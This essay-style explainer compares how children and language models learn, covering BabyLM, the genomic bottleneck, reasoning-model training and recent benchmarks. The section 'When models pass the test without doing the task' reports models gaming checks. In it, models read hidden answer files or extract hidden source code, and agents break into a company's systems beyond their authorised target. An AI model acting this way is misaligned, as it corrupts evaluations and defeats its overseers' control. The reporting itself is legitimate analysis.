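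### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied voting and two other ways for a group to outperform its members. They invented a world of people, places and companies, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

Voting worked well when the experts' mistakes were random. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

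Specialisation helps even without a vote if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about chemistry 30 per cent of the time, and a chemist is the reverse. Each is right 60 per cent of the time overall. If each writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field, a model that copies the mixture is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent of the time in both fields. If they write equally about everything, the model is right 60 per cent of the time, no better than either person overall. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, but models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

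The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which company Mara works for and another which city the company is in, and the model had to name the city. After training on 80,000 two-step facts of this kind that individual experts did know, the model answered 34 per cent of the new questions correctly. A shortcut based on simple word associations would have scored 20 per cent. More varied wording raised the model's score to 37 per cent, and letting it write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60 per cent.

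These results refute the claim that an imitator can never be better than the people it imitates. They don't refute Silver and Sutton's narrower claim, because every correct answer in the experiments followed from what somebody already knew. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. A combination of known facts can still be a real discovery if nobody has put them together before, and no person has read more than a tiny part of what a large model trains on. Current leading models can't show how capable prediction alone could make a model, because their developers also train them by reward after pretraining.

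### The supply of text

In the scaling formula, enlarging the network alone cannot bring the loss down to E, because the data term does not shrink. If network size (N) and the amount of training text (D) should grow in equal proportion, using 10,000 times as much computing requires 100 times as much text. Scaling up a training run like Llama 3's by that much would take 1,500 trillion tokens. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model had been used or soon would be, and that progress from human data alone was slowing.

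Engineers can train on the same text several times. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) reviews experiments with a fixed supply of text, in which training a smaller network for longer could use extra computing as well as training a larger one or adding a little new data. Repetition gets more use out of the text but adds no new information, and the unused text may not be what a model needs. Karpathy said in the same 2025 interview that models were weak at tasks unlike anything on the internet. People constantly meet such tasks and learn to handle them after hearing and reading far fewer words than any large language model is trained on.

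## A child and a language model learning from different amounts of data

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears roughly between 100,000 words a month in a quiet home and 1 million in a talkative one. By age 13, that adds up to between 16 million and 156 million words. Frank assumes that a keen reader gets through two or three books a week, or about 10 million words a year, so five years of reading would raise the higher figure to 206 million.

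Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a 2025 model, on 36 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026), 10 million words come to about 13 million tokens. At that rate, Llama 3's training text was about 11.5 trillion words long and Qwen3's was about 28 trillion.

| Child's experience by age 13 | Words | Llama 3's text, as a multiple | Qwen3's text, as a multiple |
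|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet home | 16 million | 740,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Talkative home | 156 million | 74,000 | 180,000 |
| Talkative home and much reading | 206 million | 56,000 | 130,000 |

Data efficiency is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. The ratios in the table exaggerate the child's advantage in data efficiency, because the two learners end up with different knowledge. Some of Llama 3's training text went into learning to answer questions about contract law, organic chemistry and several programming languages, which no 13-year-old can do. Grammar allows a closer comparison. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research finding that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children handle sentence structure much as adults do.

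### Sight, touch and conversation

Children also learn from what they see, which provides far more data than speech. The neuroscientist Kristin Koch and her colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. By age 13, a child who is awake for 14 hours a day has had their eyes open for about 240 million seconds, and their two eyes have sent about 600 terabytes. Llama 3's training text, at about 4 bytes per token, comes to 60 terabytes. By this count the child has received ten times as much data as the model, although one moment's view is usually almost the same as the next.

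Children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be essential to learning language. Touch and movement may help them in some of the same ways, by connecting words with things and with the results of actions.

Conversation lets children choose what to learn next, whereas a language model cannot ask questions during pretraining. Suppose a learner has to find the dividing point on a scale with a million positions. The learner can find it in 20 questions by asking about the middle position, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A learner who gets examples from random positions needs about 1.5 million of them on average to be certain. Few things children learn are this neat, but a child who asks "Is that a dog too?" learns more from the answer than from most overheard sentences.

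### Training models on child-sized text

If children do better only because people speak to them in a helpful way, a language model trained on the same speech should catch up. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, is the largest test of this. Teams train language models on at most 100 million words in the main track and at most 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers supply a collection of text, mostly conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but teams may use other text. Since 2025 the rules have also limited training to roughly ten passes through the text, but they don't limit computing power.

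The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Bazin and colleagues compared results from several years.

| Learner | Words in the training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
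| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words in the middle of a sentence. Its score is impressive for so little text, but its training was not much like a child's. Only about 10 per cent of the text was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, which a much larger language model wrote. GPT-BERT therefore benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

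Progress since then has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT on language tasks. The best new entry scored 58.4, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives a best English BLiMP score of 80.75 per cent for that year's 100-million-word track, as of May.

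Small models do much worse on some other tests. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 2026 10-million-word track. They scored 36 to 41 per cent on a test of everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5. On a test that asked where objects ended up after being moved around in a story, they scored 17 to 29 per cent. Guessing would score 20 if this test still offers five answers, as it did in 2025.

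Language models trained on little text also struggle to form questions with "is". To turn "The boy is happy" into a question, a learner could move the first "is" to the front. But that rule turns "The boy who is smiling is happy" into "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause. Children learn the correct rule even though they hear few sentences that distinguish the two. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 100 million words hardly did better than chance at forming questions, and that increasing the text from 10 million to 50 million words did not help.

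The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from cases like this that children must be born with constraints specific to language. The BabyLM results undermine the claim that the success of language models has already disproved his argument, because the models that form such questions correctly were trained on vastly more words than a child hears. The results do not prove him right, since a better general learning method might also find the rule from a child's amount of data.

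The quality of the text seems to explain little of the difference. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from talk with children or from Wikipedia. Adding pictures or feedback from another model has not closed the gap either. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that they ended the separate competitions for these methods partly because they did no better than text alone. Captioned photographs are a poor imitation of handling a cup while somebody talks about it, so this result is better evidence about present methods than about the value of the senses.

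More computation helps only a little when the amount of text is fixed. Gülbahar and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, larger networks fitted their training text better but did worse on new tests. They then made a network pass each word through the same layers up to 32 times, which adds computation without adding many settings. The best version used 16 passes and averaged 46.2 on three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary network.

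### The genomic bottleneck

Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn's brain. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that this explains most of what animals can do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Deer mice dig their own species' typical burrow even when foster mothers from another species raise them. An animal that can find food at birth will usually do better than one that needs a month to learn how, because some of the learners die in that month.

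The genome can't pass on these abilities as a list of connections. Each of its 3 × 10⁹ letters is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

A list of the brain's wiring would have to say which neuron each connection leads to. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, and there are about 10¹⁴ connections:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

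The list is therefore about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if every letter described the brain and the list left out how strong each connection is. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't affect very simple animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections would take about 7 kilobytes, and the worm's genome of 100 million letters could hold that list more than 3,000 times.

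In larger animals, evolution must have found compact rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. The genome can also specify how connections change with experience, with learning filling in the details. For example, the cells that map a rat's surroundings start working when a pup first explores outside the nest, but what they map depends on where the pup goes.

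Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because a genome too small to hold the details has to keep the patterns that work in many situations. The human genome wasn't forced to stay small, since lungfish have genomes 40 times larger than ours. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* models this with an outer loop for evolution and an inner loop for learning, and only a compressed description of the network passes from the outer loop to the inner one. The compression favoured simple circuits that the networks could reuse when conditions changed.

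The arithmetic proves that the genome contains rules, but not that the rules are good, since a network that starts with random connections also has a very short description. The evidence that evolution found good rules comes from colts and deer mice and, for language, from the gap between children and BabyLM models. Good rules can be short. If selection has added only about 100 kilobytes to the genome since our line split from the chimpanzees', whatever engineers are missing might fit into a short program.

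Zador also concluded that a machine would have to resemble a brain to match human abilities, but later progress in AI has weakened this part of his argument. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language. Within a few years, models with little resemblance to a brain could write fluent essays, although they needed thousands of times as much language as a child does.

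### What models may lack

Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution and thinks it produces a different kind of mind. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that engineers are building "ghosts" instead of animals, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet. He also said that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. In *The space of minds*, he contrasts an animal, which has a body and never stops learning, with a language model, which starts every session from the same fixed settings.

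Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. His best-known example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. He accepts that evolution may have prepared people to see and move well. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better learning method.

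Mathematics is a strong example. Algebra relies on older abilities that evolution favoured, but if those abilities let people learn something entirely new from a few examples, they amount to a better learning method. The teenager is a weaker example, because the ten hours come after 16 years of seeing, moving and riding in cars. It would be fairer to compare the teenager with a pretrained model.

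In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it acts. Squirrels, for example, learn from the consequences of their actions all their lives, without a separate training stage. The argument applies less well to children, who learn nearly all their words from other people. Pretraining does leave out learning from consequences, but the BabyLM models that learned from feedback did not show that adding it closes the gap between models and children.

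### Can machines do without it?

Some researchers argue that the comparison is unfair unless we count the evolution of the brain as part of the child's training. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training a neural network, because that training has to replace both evolution and childhood learning.

The child's genetic inheritance is small when measured in bytes, however. The words a child hears in a talkative home by the age of 13 would fill about 0.9 gigabytes as text, and the genome adds at most 0.75. Llama 3's 60 terabytes of training text are 64,000 times the child's text, and 36,000 times the text and genome together. A byte of genome may be worth far more than a byte of text, since selection tested it on countless animals. If so, the child starts with a better way of learning, and evolution explains where it came from. The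 model has an inheritance too, because people with evolved brains wrote nearly everything it trained on.

Others point out that a trained model can learn from a few examples in its prompt. If a user invents a word, defines it and asks for a sentence with it, a good model will usually succeed at once. On this view, pretraining is the model's evolution, and we should compare the child with the finished model. This is a good reply, and it suggests that much of the extra data is needed only once. But Charpentier and colleagues could not rely on this ability in BabyLM models, because it does not develop robustly from so little text. They cite work in which the parts of a network that continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt formed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times the number of words a child in a talkative home hears by age 13.

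Learning from a prompt doesn't change the network, so a language model starts the next conversation without what it learned. Developers can save notes and insert them into later prompts, which works for facts and instructions but is a poor substitute for months of practice. To make a lesson permanent, they have to train the network further, which can make it worse at things it already does well.

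Yang and colleagues studied this problem in small models. Training a model on one kind of relation could improve its performance on that task but worsen its ordinary language ability. In some of their controlled tests, a model recovered its performance on familiar items after further training but could no longer apply the same skill to new names. A test that used only familiar items would have missed the loss. Training the model on a new skill while penalising changes to its predictions on ordinary text worked better than simply continuing the training. The models were still in development and had been trained on 10 million words, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work in a large model that learns from its users every day. If such a model could learn reliably, people would lose one of their clearest advantages, and each copy of the model could benefit from what the others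 had learned.

The most practical reply is that a machine with plenty of data does not need to learn efficiently. AlphaGo Zero needed 29 million games to reach its final strength, but needing so many did not make it weaker at Go. Companies can also train a model once and run many copies of it. If a million copies of Llama 3 are running, its training took 11.5 million words per copy, which is less than a child hears even in a home where people speak little.

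AI systems that learn inefficiently from data may help find more efficient methods. Yang and colleagues say that an AI system, Qiushi Engine, did the research behind their BabyLM entry on its own, from reading the literature to running the experiments. The entry had the highest overall score in its track on 8 September 2026, but it led the best outside entry by only 0.45 points. The description of how the system worked comes from its developers.

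A language model cannot rely on abundant data for tasks where the data do not exist. A doctor may see a rare disease in only three patients, and a new employee has to learn how one particular office works from a few weeks there. Engineers can sometimes generate practice material, as they did for Go, but only if they can simulate the task or check the answers easily. An experiment that takes a year gives one result a year whether a person or a machine is learning from it, so the one that learns more from each result will make faster progress.

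## Reasoning models trained on tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a computer can check the work. It can compare a final answer with the known one, or run a program against a set of tests. AI companies now use such checks to train language models further after pretraining, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No established method comes closer to rewarding problem-solving itself. The resulting models write out their reasoning, often at great length, before they answer, so people call them reasoning models.

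OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1, in 2024 but kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that was trained on tasks with checkable answers straight after pretraining, without first being trained on human examples of how to reason.

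### Sixteen answers to each question

Each training step used 32 questions and went as follows.

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question. It picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, r, of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The computer works out how far each reward is from the average for that question: A = (r − average) ÷ standard deviation.
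4. Gradient descent makes the answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, in proportion to A.

The team also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but the example below leaves out this reward. They kept training stable by limiting how much one update could change an answer's probability and by penalizing the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

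Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets 0.75 ÷ 0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43 = −0.58.

| Right answers out of 16 | A for each right answer | A for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. So engineers need questions that the model solves only some of the time.

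The model wrote about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 training steps, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Its score for a single try on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When it chose the most common of several answers, it scored 86.7 per cent. Both results are well above the average for human competitors. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it went back over earlier steps more often, although nobody had taught it to do so.

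This kind of training provides little information per answer. A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit, so 5.3 million verdicts contain less than 0.7 megabytes. The verdict also applies to the whole answer, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long, so a pointless detour in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. AlphaGo Zero could also learn from its tree search at every move, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero could draw only on its own attempts and what it had learned in pretraining. Guo and colleagues attribute much of their result to pretraining and describe their method as a way of unlocking potential that the model already had.

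### Does the training add ability?

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Researchers use pass@k with a large k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare trained models with their base models. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when both had many tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, one base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use solutions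 it could already find, but leaves it unable to find some others.

Both effects can occur together. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60 per cent on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The average score on one try rises from 1 to 30 per cent. But given 256 tries at each problem, the trained model solves only the first, while the base model would probably solve both.

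A model that makes hundreds of attempts may also get some answers right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and reports that by this measure training helps at every number of attempts. But luck cannot explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Base models also caught up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

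A different explanation is that engineers train for too long on questions the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model gets a question right once in eight tries, it would almost certainly get it right in 256. More training on that question cannot widen the range of problems the model can solve, but it can make the model lose other ways of solving them. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, the average score on one try barely rose, from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the score for 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the team trained only on questions the model had failed in all eight tries, which their version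 of the method allows, the range of problems it could solve on difficult tests grew beyond the base model's.

Researchers have also studied what training changes inside the networks. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its working and measured how clearly the mistakes showed up in its internal activity. They showed up equally clearly at every stage. But the model's score with one try per problem rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, so there may have been little change to find. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training mostly amplified reasoning features that the base model already had, but that 13 other features were undetectable at first and seem to have formed during training.

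The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a large enough gain in reliability is in practice a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this point about long problems, in which the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it will complete a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 tries. If that figure rises to 98 per cent, it will succeed in more than a third of its tries, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

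Reinforcement learning makes fast progress at first by favouring methods the model already uses occasionally, much as selection on the guppies used variants the founding fish already carried. How much it adds after that is unclear. These experiments used fairly small models and short training, and leading companies do not publish enough about their own runs to settle the question.

### Mathematics beyond the textbooks

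FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, consists of unpublished maths problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its research-level problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent. No ordinary human score exists for comparison, because the problems come from many specialised fields and few mathematicians could attempt more than a handful.

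Unlike Tier 4 problems, whose answers somebody already knew, open problems have no known solution that a model could have seen. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and hundreds were still open at the start of 2026, when AI systems had begun to solve a few. A model that solves an open problem has done something no person has done, but this is weaker evidence of its ability if few people have tried. The cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that dates from the 1970s, is a stronger example because it is famous. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) lists it among the problems that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved.

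If the proof is correct, it only partly weakens Silver and Sutton's doubt that training on human text can take a machine past human knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol did not learn from text alone, and nobody outside the company can say how much the later training contributed. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well, because a mathematician can check a finished proof line by line.

### Games without instructions

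ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to a test of general intelligence as defined here. It puts a player into a simple game with no instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

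The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level it is

(actions the human needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI scores 1 per cent. "The human" is the second-best of ten first-time players, so 100 per cent is well above what an average person would get. Someone who solved every level with one and a half times as many actions would score 44 per cent.

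ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model. The standard one, which produced the lower score, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

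People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the second harness arguably gives the fairer comparison with them. The standard one is better for comparing models from different companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, as accepting general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejecting software made for the test. Similar settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, so part of that model's apparent weakness at games came from how people had connected it to them.

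ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, presumably in the more favourable setup. In these small games, a machine can now learn unfamiliar rules from about as much experience as a person needs. This is evidence against the view that language models must learn much less efficiently than people. However, the comparison covers only learning within a single session, after Astra had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and practice.

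### Research that its authors rejected

Scientific research has no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the web on its own. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for the model, plus further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

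The human graders rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started with ideas much like the original researchers'. But they gave up their best ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked sets of data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. Both used less than half of their credit for the model. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

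Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them, so they may have judged them harshly. A second system, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. The study did not include the newer models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Still, the failures fit how engineers train these models. Engineers can easily reward an agent for making a program run, but it is hard to reward it for recognising that a line of research deserves another week.

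### When models pass the test without doing the task

A right answer is still a proxy for good reasoning. In the example with 16 answers, suppose the model reached two of the four correct ones by solving the problem and the other two by reading the expected answer in a file the engineers had forgotten to hide. All four get +1.73. Training then reinforces cheating as strongly as honest work, and if cheating is easier, it can become the model's usual method.

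DeepSeek's engineers avoided one version of this problem by grading answers with fixed rules where they could. For writing and other tasks without such rules, they used a second neural network to predict which answers people would prefer. The main model could learn to exploit that network's mistakes, so they used its predictions as rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Companies also choose between versions of a model by seeing which one users like best, which Karpathy thinks selects for flattery.

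METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its programming tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The test includes more than 100 programming tasks, and METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-4's was about 3.5 minutes.

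| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The first could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this first figure is about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The last is almost seven working weeks. METR judged from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

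Tests can also reject correct answers, and a model trained on faulty tests learns to satisfy their errors as well as their valid requirements. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even a perfect programmer might therefore fail about one in six of the 500 problems. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems before GPT-6 Astra was tested on them.

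AI agents sometimes exploit systems outside the test they are taking. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but on only one test, and METR had warned in June that if later models misbehaved less visibly, they might have learned to avoid detection.

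Premise 3 was that engineers can reward cognitive performance directly. With checkable tasks they come close to doing this, and the gains have been large. But as a model becomes more capable, it also gets better at finding ways to earn the reward without solving the task as intended, so engineers have to keep improving the checks.

### Did survival demand more generality?

Karpathy argued in November 2025 that animals evolved under more pressure for general intelligence than language models face in training, because animals had to handle many kinds of task in a hostile world where "failing at any task means death". A language model that miscounts the letters in a word faces no comparable penalty. He therefore expects language models to have more uneven abilities than animals, very strong on what engineers trained them to do and oddly weak in places elsewhere.

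Selection for survival puts particular pressure on an animal's worst weakness, whereas training a model on its average score does not. If an animal faces three dangers and survives them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, its chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Raising the lowest probability to 0.2 doubles that chance. If a model has the same three numbers as test scores, its average is 0.63. The same improvement raises that average by only 0.03, and raising one of the 0.9 scores to 1 would raise it just as much. Engineers could put similar pressure on a model's weaknesses by giving extra weight to its lowest scores, but only for weaknesses they know about and can test.

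Taken literally, Karpathy's claim is too strong, because animals can survive without many abilities. Cave fish have lost their eyes, and moles see very little. Most people cannot quickly multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, an ability their ancestors did not need to survive. Selection acts only on the tasks that an animal's way of life presents, and many species live well with a narrow set of skills. A varied and changeable way of life would favour broad learning ability, as may have happened with human ancestors, but it would not favour every ability equally.

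People can also do algebra and programming, which survival never required, because older abilities transferred to these tasks. The corresponding question for machines is whether practice on checkable problems improves performance on tasks they weren't trained on.

Some of what models learn from tasks with checkable answers carries over to other kinds of questions. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained models on one type of question about cause and effect and tested them on other types. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over better than those learned from example answers. Models with 3 billion parameters could not reason about the questions before or after training. The transfer was therefore within one formal subject, and only in models that already had some competence.

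DeepSeek's results suggest that training on reasoning tasks helps less with tasks that are less like them. One round of training focused on reasoning raised an intermediate model's AIME score from 59.0 to 74.0 per cent but lowered its score on Arena-Hard, a test of how well models answer difficult user requests, from 77.0 to 73.2. The final model scored 92.3 on Arena-Hard, but only after DeepSeek had also trained it on general requests.

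High scores on puzzle games may also come from training on similar games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, almost four times the previous record, but its developers could see the test's format before they finished the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but scored below the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results fit that explanation, though one private test cannot show what the company did. GPT-6 Astra also came out after the format was public, so its score is open to the same doubt.

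Training on many kinds of task can still produce broad ability. If engineers add enough kinds, more of the tasks people care about will resemble one the model was trained on. This takes more work than finding a general learning method, and it leaves gaps wherever nobody has built a suitable task.

### Forecasts and what they count as human-level

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In aggregate, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended on the wording. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in a similar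 survey the year before. The survey predates the first reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of how researchers would answer now.

Karpathy, in his October 2025 interview with Patel, put artificial general intelligence about a decade away. He meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Guo and colleagues give no date, but they expect machines to surpass people at any task whose results a program can reliably check, however hard people find it, and to progress more slowly where no such check exists.

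Experts can misjudge even existing AI systems. Before the study of AI-written research, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. Nearly all who answered expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents fixed all but one of these errors. The collaborators also put the chance that the papers would earn at least a weak acceptance at 30 per cent (median estimate), but neither paper came close to one.

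None of these definitions quite matches the conclusion of the argument about aim, that machines will surpass people in general intelligence. A company could build a system that does every existing job well by training it separately on each one. That system would meet the survey's definition and Karpathy's, but it might take longer than a person to learn a job created after its training ended.
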